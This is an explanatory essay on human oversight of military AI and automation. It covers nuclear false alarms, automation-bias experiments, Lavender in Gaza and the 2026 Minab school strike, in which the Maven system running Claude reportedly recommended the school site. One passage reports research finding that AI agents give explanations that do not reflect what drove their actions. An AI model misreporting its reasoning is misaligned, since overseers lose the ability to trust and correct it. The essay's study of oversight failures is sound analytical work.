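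During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. According to former CIA director Robert Gates, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980.

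On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. By the standard account, the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. American land-based missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only a few minutes to advise his superiors. He did not trust the new system and doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that he did not pass the warning on. Petrov himself later said that he had phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Ground radars never picked up any missiles. A declassified 1990 report concluded that the United States may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year (The World, *Declassified document casts a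 new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015).

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast on a path like that of a missile from an American submarine. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A submarine missile would have left only minutes to respond, and the crews used those minutes to keep tracking the rocket until they could tell from its path that it would not land in Russia.

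Unlike the other three alarms, the 1995 alarm came from a real rocket, so a second sensor would have confirmed it. The missiles were also real in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched them from a submarine in an exercise. The predicted landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. American officers called off their conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles had come down in the Soviet Far East, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). Using two kinds of sensor protects well against a false signal, but it doesn't show why someone launched a real rocket. To work that out, crews need advance notice, knowledge of the political situation or enough time to see where the rocket is going.

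### Safeguards or luck?

Hart and Goldwater thought that, "in a real sense", the whole system had worked properly in June 1980 because people caught the machine error before anyone did anything irrevocable. Brown reached a similar conclusion about November 1979. Forty years later, Chambers and colleagues wrote that officers had recognized every false missile warning as false before it led to a presidential decision.

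According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes for what were really failures of organisation and design. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night, or if relations had been worse, the same alarms could have led to much more dangerous reactions. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote at the time that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of "complacency" about them. Brown assured Carter in 1979 that a new rule for test computers eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Seven months later, after three more false alerts with other causes, he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

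The absence of a mistaken launch is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose that each of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 had a one-in-four chance of ending in a launch. There would still have been about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that all four ended safely. Hardly anyone believes the risk was that high, but four good outcomes can't rule it out. The 147 lower-level conferences show that crews were good at filtering out ordinary false signals. They provide little evidence of how a president would behave in a missile attack conference, because no conference reached that level.

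In November 1979 and June 1980, crews exposed the errors by comparing NORAD's version of the data with data directly from the sensors. Designers had given several command posts this direct access as a safeguard, so any competent crew could make the comparison. The case for luck is strongest in 1983, when far more depended on which officer was on duty, although Petrov's superiors could also have waited for the radars. Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite mistake, questioning whether the crews could have handled a real attack if bad data had come first.

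### AI in the warning chain

American systems already use some automation to detect and track launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects that would go further. In 2024, the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by examining each object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

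The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). By contrast, the outside experts Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They add that some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyberattack. Both can be true, because the commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data, which need not involve the warning sequence.

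Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. Scharre and Depp's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk if governments used it properly. The benefit could be large. In the illustrative example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would raise the chance that a single alarm reflects a real attack from about 1% to about 9%. Software could also look for failing sensors. After June 1980, NORAD similarly added automatic checks that its outgoing messages matched the incoming data.

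Even an instant and perfect assessment of the first satellite data would save only three minutes, because that is how long warning teams take in Blair's timeline. That would still double the time that Lewis thinks a president has. But the second kind of evidence, from radar, would arrive when it does now, because software can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner.

The most basic objection is a shortage of examples. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) explains that a machine-learning system learns patterns from its training data and applies them to new inputs. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists shortcomings in that data among the technical risks, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is very little real data on nuclear war. Decades of missile tests have produced plenty of examples of launches, so software may learn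 to recognise a missile very well, but it has almost no examples of a nuclear attack to learn from.

Developers can fill the gap in training data with simulated attacks, but the false alarm of November 1979 shows the danger. The attack on NORAD's screens was itself a simulation. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says it had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack. Software trained on such simulations might have been more confident in the warning than the officers were.

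The lack of real attacks also makes it hard to tell whether the software's confidence scores are calibrated. Testers can measure how often the software gives a false alarm on an ordinary day, but they have no real attacks to check a high score against. Schwartz and Horowitz add that machine-learning systems are especially opaque, so an officer may not be able to find out why a score is high. Combining the data into one score could make this even harder. In June 1980, officers spotted the error by comparing two displays that disagreed. If software had merged the displays into a single score, they might have missed the disagreement unless the software was designed to report it.

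Faster assessment could also lead leaders to decide sooner rather than think longer. The Arms Control Association warns that the speed that makes AI attractive may weaken human oversight, and Schwartz and Horowitz fear automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Whether leaders use the saved minutes to deliberate depends on military procedure, which governments can set, and perhaps on how secure those governments feel. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident they can retaliate after an attack are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. This fits the threshold rule, since a state with secure submarines loses little by waiting.

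### Threats that a computer would carry out

Some governments might want less human judgement in the decision. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if an American attack killed its leaders. Once someone had activated it, sensors monitored for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and communication with the leadership was lost, the system passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Because it required an explosion on Soviet soil, it was not a launch-on-warning system, and a false radar track alone could not have triggered it.

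In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state could use automation for aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would lead to the attacker's own destruction, but it is easier to believe if a computer will carry it out regardless. Strategists usually compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a good chance of winning, because only the other driver can still swerve.

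The evidence comes from three survey experiments in Britain, the first with 800 members of the public, the second with about 1,060 more, and the third with 117 members of Parliament. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear attack if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In the first experiment, people who read the automated version put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version.

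Schwartz and Horowitz describe the results across the three studies as "somewhat inconsistent". The scenario made the threat unusually believable because, in it, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which a real government might struggle to prove. Between 42% and 47% of people in the first experiment still supported military action. The experiments measured opinions about an imaginary crisis, which may be a poor guide to what leaders would do in a real one.

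Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control, though Russia has not. The automation that makes the threat credible also makes it dangerous, because the system in their scenario, unlike Perimeter, would act on a warning alone. If its sensors mistook a research rocket or a patch of sunlit cloud for a NATO missile, it would launch a nuclear weapon, and no officer in Petrov's position could question the warning first.

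## Can people oversee decisions made in seconds or minutes?

*Human oversight* is a person's ability to understand, correct or stop what a system does before harm results. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to do this, and an American president might have two minutes with both kinds of warning evidence. Oversight can fail because people have too little time or information, stop paying attention, or trust the machine when other evidence should raise doubt. These causes often occur together, but each needs its own remedy.

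### Too little time

A reviewer who needs three minutes to check a proposed target can check 20 in an hour. If software proposes 60 an hour, the reviewer must either leave 40 unchecked or spend one minute on each. Telling the reviewer to be careful won't help, and an on-screen explanation may make things worse because it takes time to read. Fewer proposals or more reviewers would solve the problem. But extra reviewers are little use against a single incoming missile, because they all face the same deadline. Only earlier detection or a response that can safely wait gives them more time.

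Armed forces often want AI so they can act faster. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* describes ATLAS, a US Army program meant to help vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they can by hand. Oversight improves if commanders have crews spend the time saved checking targets, but not if they have them attack three times as many.

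### Too little information

More time helps only if it brings new evidence, as it would have for the crew that shot down the Tornado. People need a source of evidence that doesn't share the machine's errors, such as the direct sensor data that exposed NORAD's false alarms or the camera on the newer Phalanx.

People who oversee these decisions need to know where a conclusion came from. In September 2026, news broke that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false, AI-assisted intelligence report. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, says that bad officers have always failed to question their sources. She says AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

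Asking the software to explain its decisions may not solve this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, can give reasons that don't reflect what drove their actions. A good record in peacetime may also mislead an operator. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decisions.

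### Lapses of attention

Watching a machine that is nearly always right is dull. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an AI agent's requests stop looking closely at them. They connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails.

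Making the machine more reliable does not solve this problem, because operators get even less practice when failures are rarer. Messages telling people to double-check do not solve it either, unless people have the means to do so. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue, keeping up their manual skills, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Commanders could also give crews simulated faults to find, although the alarm of November 1979 shows why such tests must stay off live displays.

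Much of this evidence comes from civilian work, especially programming. Military crews may stay more alert because they have drills and fixed shifts, and their own lives are at risk. But the Patriot crews of 2003 were watching for an event far rarer than a software bug, which may have made it harder to stay alert.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). In 2004, the engineer and former Navy pilot Mary Cummings argued that people tend to ignore contrary evidence or stop looking for it once a computer offers a solution, and warned that urgency could make this worse. Much of the early research concerned aviation and used small samples.

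*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look and could not see the whole aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

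Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often right, and these figures measure how readily people rely on AI and only indirectly how often it misleads them.

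In a later experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) measured the mistakes, giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. For this comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw. In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so even a careful participant could not tell whether the advice was right.

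Across all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. So even the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, on a simple task with the evidence in front of them.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, leaving nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials in total, and the paper reports 516. The same problem probably makes the automation bias rates too low,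 because wrong advice cannot mislead someone who has already given the same wrong answer.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment can't show this. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. They also took the survey three years after the public did, and people who choose West Point may differ in other ways. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), which suggests good judgement, while the public made almost no distinction. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, and no lives were at stake.

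Real operators may also do worse than the people in these experiments, who all answered before receiving advice. A target-recommending program normally shows its answer first, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. Where time allows, asking operators to commit to a judgement before they see the program's should reduce this bias.

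According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti supports designs that make people question the output and verify it independently. They add that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. Better software does not eliminate automation bias either. They quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

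### How many errors get through?

Suppose that a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% are wrong, the upper error rate that Keating cites for Lavender, an Israeli targeting program. Reviewers who catch 60% of the 100 errors let 40 through. If haste cuts their catch rate to 20%, they let 80 through. In general, with *N* recommendations, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, the number of errors that get through is

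*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

| Recommendations | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 10% | 20% | 240 |

In the third row, engineers have halved the program's error rate from the first row, but just as many errors get through because reviewers trust the program more. In the last row, a unit has used the program to work three times as fast, and six times as many errors get through as in the first row.

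A second reviewer who independently caught 60% of the remaining errors would cut the 40 in the first row to 16. But one with the same screen and training will tend to miss the same errors as the first. The catch rate also doesn't count correct recommendations that reviewers reject. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but make the program useless, so a fair test has to count both kinds of mistake.

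These catch rates are illustrative. The cadets resisted most wrong advice, which suggests that 20% is too low for a simple visual check. That is less clear for a target recommendation based on intelligence the reviewer cannot see.

### The USS Vincennes

The calculation leaves out cases in which the machine is right and people make the error, as happened on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with missile control, recorded the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless identified it as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward the ship. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat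 and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Someone had reported an F-14 early on, and the crew seem to have interpreted later information to fit that report. Aegis measured the aircraft's height and received its code correctly, but people decided what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that Aegis correctly identified it as a civilian airliner.

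The crew would have done better to trust the machine's data, so automation bias can't explain this disaster. They had very little time and also had to watch the gunboats. The correct altitude was available on board but hard to use, because the large displays did not show it and operators had to read it as numbers on a smaller screen. A "climbing" or "descending" label might have helped more than another officer.

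The *Vincennes* shows that having a person in the loop does not guarantee safety. People had full authority to stop the attack, and their errors caused it. Removing them would not necessarily have made the ship safer. A climbing aircraft can still be hostile, and a program set to fire on any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings might also have shot down the airliner. Petrov's doubts corrected a machine's error in 1983, and the data recorded aboard the *Vincennes* could have corrected the crew's. People and machines can check each other if they make different mistakes and someone notices when they disagree. The *Vincennes* had no alarm to tell the captain that a spoken report contradicted the recorded altitude.

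### When the facts are right

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) argues that leaders can make a terrible decision about using nuclear weapons even with accurate information. One reason is *psychic numbing*, in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number who suffer. Another is that an urgent goal, such as saving troops, can crowd out concern for more distant harms, such as ruined harvests and mass starvation.

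Their main evidence is a survey experiment from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a major city would end the fighting sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million, 20 times as many.

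The participants then saw both nuclear options side by side, one that would kill 100,000 people and one that would kill 2 million. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller one, which looked better by comparison.

The first result may reflect principle rather than numbing, since some people may accept or reject nuclear weapons whatever the death toll. The rise to 40% is harder to explain that way, and it matters more for decision-support systems. Whoever chooses the options on a president's list can influence the decision even if every casualty estimate is accurate. Adding a non-nuclear option is not enough to prevent this, since participants could already choose to continue the ground war.

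Slovic and Lin expect AI to make such misjudgements more likely by producing warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official reads too much into the movement. The argument is plausible, but the survey did not test it, since it involved no AI and the participants were members of the public. A closer test would put advisers into a simulated crisis with uncertain reports and AI-assisted inputs, as the European Leadership Network (2026) did with a prototype at a workshop.

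More time would help only partly. In an earlier paper, from 2020, Slovic and Lin wrote that fast, intuitive reactions "may be the worst way" to make nuclear decisions. But the people in the survey showed these effects even though no missiles were coming toward them. Slovic and Lin therefore want institutions to restrain leaders' worst impulses. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* similarly calls for better decision processes and clearer assessment of the consequences.

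### What is left for the person to decide

*Meaningful human control* is the contested standard that people must have enough information, time and authority to be answerable for a use of force. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that the phrase still has no agreed definition. The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can meet such a standard with AI-enabled weapons, even if they approve every attack.

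Schwarz argues that an AI targeting system shapes what its operator sees and which choices seem available. She therefore rejects the common assumption that a weapon is a neutral tool, fully under its user's control, though that assumption is reasonable for a rifle. ATLAS, for example, gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" and leaves the person to decide which are hostile. The Army can truthfully say that a human decides, but the human chooses from a list made by software, under pressure to keep up with it, and often without being able to follow how it reached its results. Schwarz believes that people in this position gradually adopt the priorities built into the system, speed and efficiency, which leaves less room for moral judgement.

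If she is right, even perfect error-checking would not be enough. A reviewer could catch every civilian truck that the software mistakes for a military one, yet only ever answer the question "Is this an enemy truck?" The reviewer may never consider whether destroying an enemy truck is worth the risk to people nearby, or whether to wait until they leave.

Critics can reply that this problem is older than AI. Intelligence officers have always chosen which targets a commander sees, and an overworked staff can also narrow the choices. Software that does the tedious searching could even leave people more time for moral questions. Schwarz's case rests on an analysis of how people and machines work together, which doesn't measure the size of the effect. An experiment could do so by comparing how often officers ask about civilians, or decline a lawful attack, with and without an AI-generated list.

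### Slower, narrower or settled in advance

Armed forces could keep these systems and change how people work with them. The simplest change is to slow down when speed matters little. A commander planning to strike a warehouse can usually wait an extra hour, and could limit the number of targets each reviewer handles per shift. The crew of a ship under missile attack doesn't have that time. More time also does little to help a reviewer who has no independent information.

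Narrower tasks can help with both problems. A reviewer whose only job is to look for civilians in recent images has a clear question, relevant evidence and a reason to disagree with the software. The risk is that nobody puts the separate answers together, so someone still has to judge the attack as a whole.

Training is promising, but its effect depends on what it teaches. The cadets had learned to use AI responsibly and were less easily misled. The Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, which made oversight worse. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures tell operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than the individual's bias.

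People can also control a weapon before it is switched on. Lee writes in *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that neither conventional just war ethics nor the law of war requires continuous human control. He quotes a British minister who said in 2013 that, for defensive weapons with an automatic mode, "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters". Setting the parameters in advance suits the ship's gun because planners have time to consult lawyers and to test and debate the settings, and nobody has to judge each target in seconds.

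Setting limits beforehand solves the problem of time much better than the problem of information, as the Patriot's broad criteria showed in 2003. The limits are safest when they cover a small area and a short period, and when someone can still cancel the attack. Schwarz could add that choosing a category of target differs from judging whether to kill the particular people who turn out to be there. Lee would ask whether the alternatives are better, since he treats the ethics of war as a choice between better and worse options rather than between good and evil.

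Governments can set limits for nuclear weapons too. In 2024, the United States and China agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch them. The agreement keeps a person in the decision but doesn't give that person more time or better information. A rule against launching on warning alone would remove the deadline, but it would put land-based missiles at some risk.

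## What has happened when militaries relied on AI for targets and warnings?

Researchers who tested automation bias knew which advice was wrong, but in a war, outsiders seldom learn what a program recommended, how long anyone spent checking it, or what was at the place a missile hit. Most of the public evidence about AI in recent wars comes from journalists' interviews with anonymous officers and officials, and it mainly concerns decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons.

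### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli software that reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. The best-known account of it is Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said the software learned the habits of known militants, such as changing phones often, and then gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

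About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a few hundred of the names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. Commanders then let officers treat the list almost as an order. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

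Short checks were tempting because they saved so much time. At 20 seconds per name, ten officers working ten hours a day could check 37,000 names in about two days, compared with two months at ten minutes per name. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, although Israel did not attack everyone on the list.

The 90% figure also can't be assumed to hold for every target list. A sample of a few hundred is large enough to measure the accuracy of one list at one time. But an officer told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that a broad definition brought in police and civil defence workers. A sample taken under a narrow definition is poor evidence of the accuracy of a list made under a broad one.

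Even when Lavender correctly identified a militant, the strike on him could kill many civilians. According to the officers, other software alerted them when a marked man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him at night. They said that in the first weeks, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People set that limit, and it would have been the same if Lavender had been perfectly accurate.

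The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to check independently that each target was lawful. The rules may well have required this, but officers under pressure may not have followed them. The two sides also disagree about whether the software made predictions. In a 2023 talk that The Guardian later reported, an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from the known ones. This makes the +972 account more believable, but it doesn't confirm the 20 seconds or the error rate. Both figures rest on anonymous testimony, and the army has not published records that could confirm or refute them.

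### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The likely target was the naval base next door, run by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Sources give different death tolls. Egypt Independent gives the figures from Iranian state media, and L'Orient Today's *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (2026) gives the Iranian government's. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the other two counts below.

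| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian government | More than 175 | Not separated from teachers |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |

The two lower totals are probably closer to the truth, because they nearly agree and are more detailed. The prosecutor listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, one short of the stated total.

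The school had once stood inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating them to between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website, but American databases still listed the site as military.

Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the mistake in September 2026, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises its findings. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A US military analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The correction never reached the people who planned the strike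 more than six years later.

### What part did Maven play?

The planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. US officials said that it identified high-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Claude, a large language model made by the AI company Anthropic, ran inside the system. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps to find points of interest but does not create targets directly.

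Accounts of Maven's part in this strike differ too. In March, officials thought AI was unlikely to have caused the mistake, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. These claims are compatible. If a database lists a school as a naval building, a program can recommend it without making a new mistake, and a person can then approve it.

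It is also unclear whether the software gave any warning. Erfan writes that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that it did not for Minab. If so, they made an error of omission, taking the lack of an alarm to mean that the record was sound. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

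Perhaps the platform warned that the record was old, but Maven did not detect that it was wrong. The difference matters for preventing another such strike, because better software could help if nobody received a useful warning but would do little if commanders chose to skip the warnings they had.

Nobody has published how long the reviewers spent on the school. According to Erfan, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours. As a hypothetical illustration, if ten teams had reviewed 1,000 targets nonstop during that day, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners could also have checked many targets beforehand, and three days of nonstop work by the same ten teams would have allowed about 43 minutes each.

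Even 43 minutes might not have been enough. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that people with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

### Was AI to blame?

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a longer series of American errors. In Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. These strikes show that armed forces can attack the wrong place without a program like Maven.

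The Pentagon had also weakened its own safeguards. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a program for reducing civilian harm, and that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. The program had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Erfan adds that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

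A link between the two databases, a warning that someone heeded, or a review by a person whose job was to look for civilians might have saved the school. Removing Maven might not have been enough, because planners working by hand would have read the same database. But they might not have managed 1,000 targets in a day, and a minor naval building might never have reached the top of the list. The strongest argument against AI here is that, although it didn't create the false record, it may have helped the military act on far more records than anyone could check.

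### The inquiry and the UN finding

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Egypt Independent reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the leader of Central Command, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had still not directly accepted blame, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

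That month, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack on the school, which is a war crime. In report A/HRC/63/61, the mission held that failing to update the database and confirm the target was "more than mere negligence". In its view, American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

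This goes further than Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which treated the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Negligent people should have known about a risk, while reckless people know about it and go ahead. The warnings that CNN's sources described would support the charge of recklessness, although people who knew that a record was old did not necessarily know that children were in the building. An attack can be reckless without being deliberate, so President Trump's statement in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose does not rebut the charge. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require for a conviction.

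Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing targets before a strike. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

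These checks address the right problem, but Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an error it catches may reappear in another program. The checks also take time. If Maven flagged 200 of 1,000 targets and a team needed an hour to investigate each flag, ten teams would need 20 hours. A commander who wanted to strike all 1,000 that day would have a strong reason to ignore the flags.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

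In spring 2026, during the same war, the US military circulated a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed the episode in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

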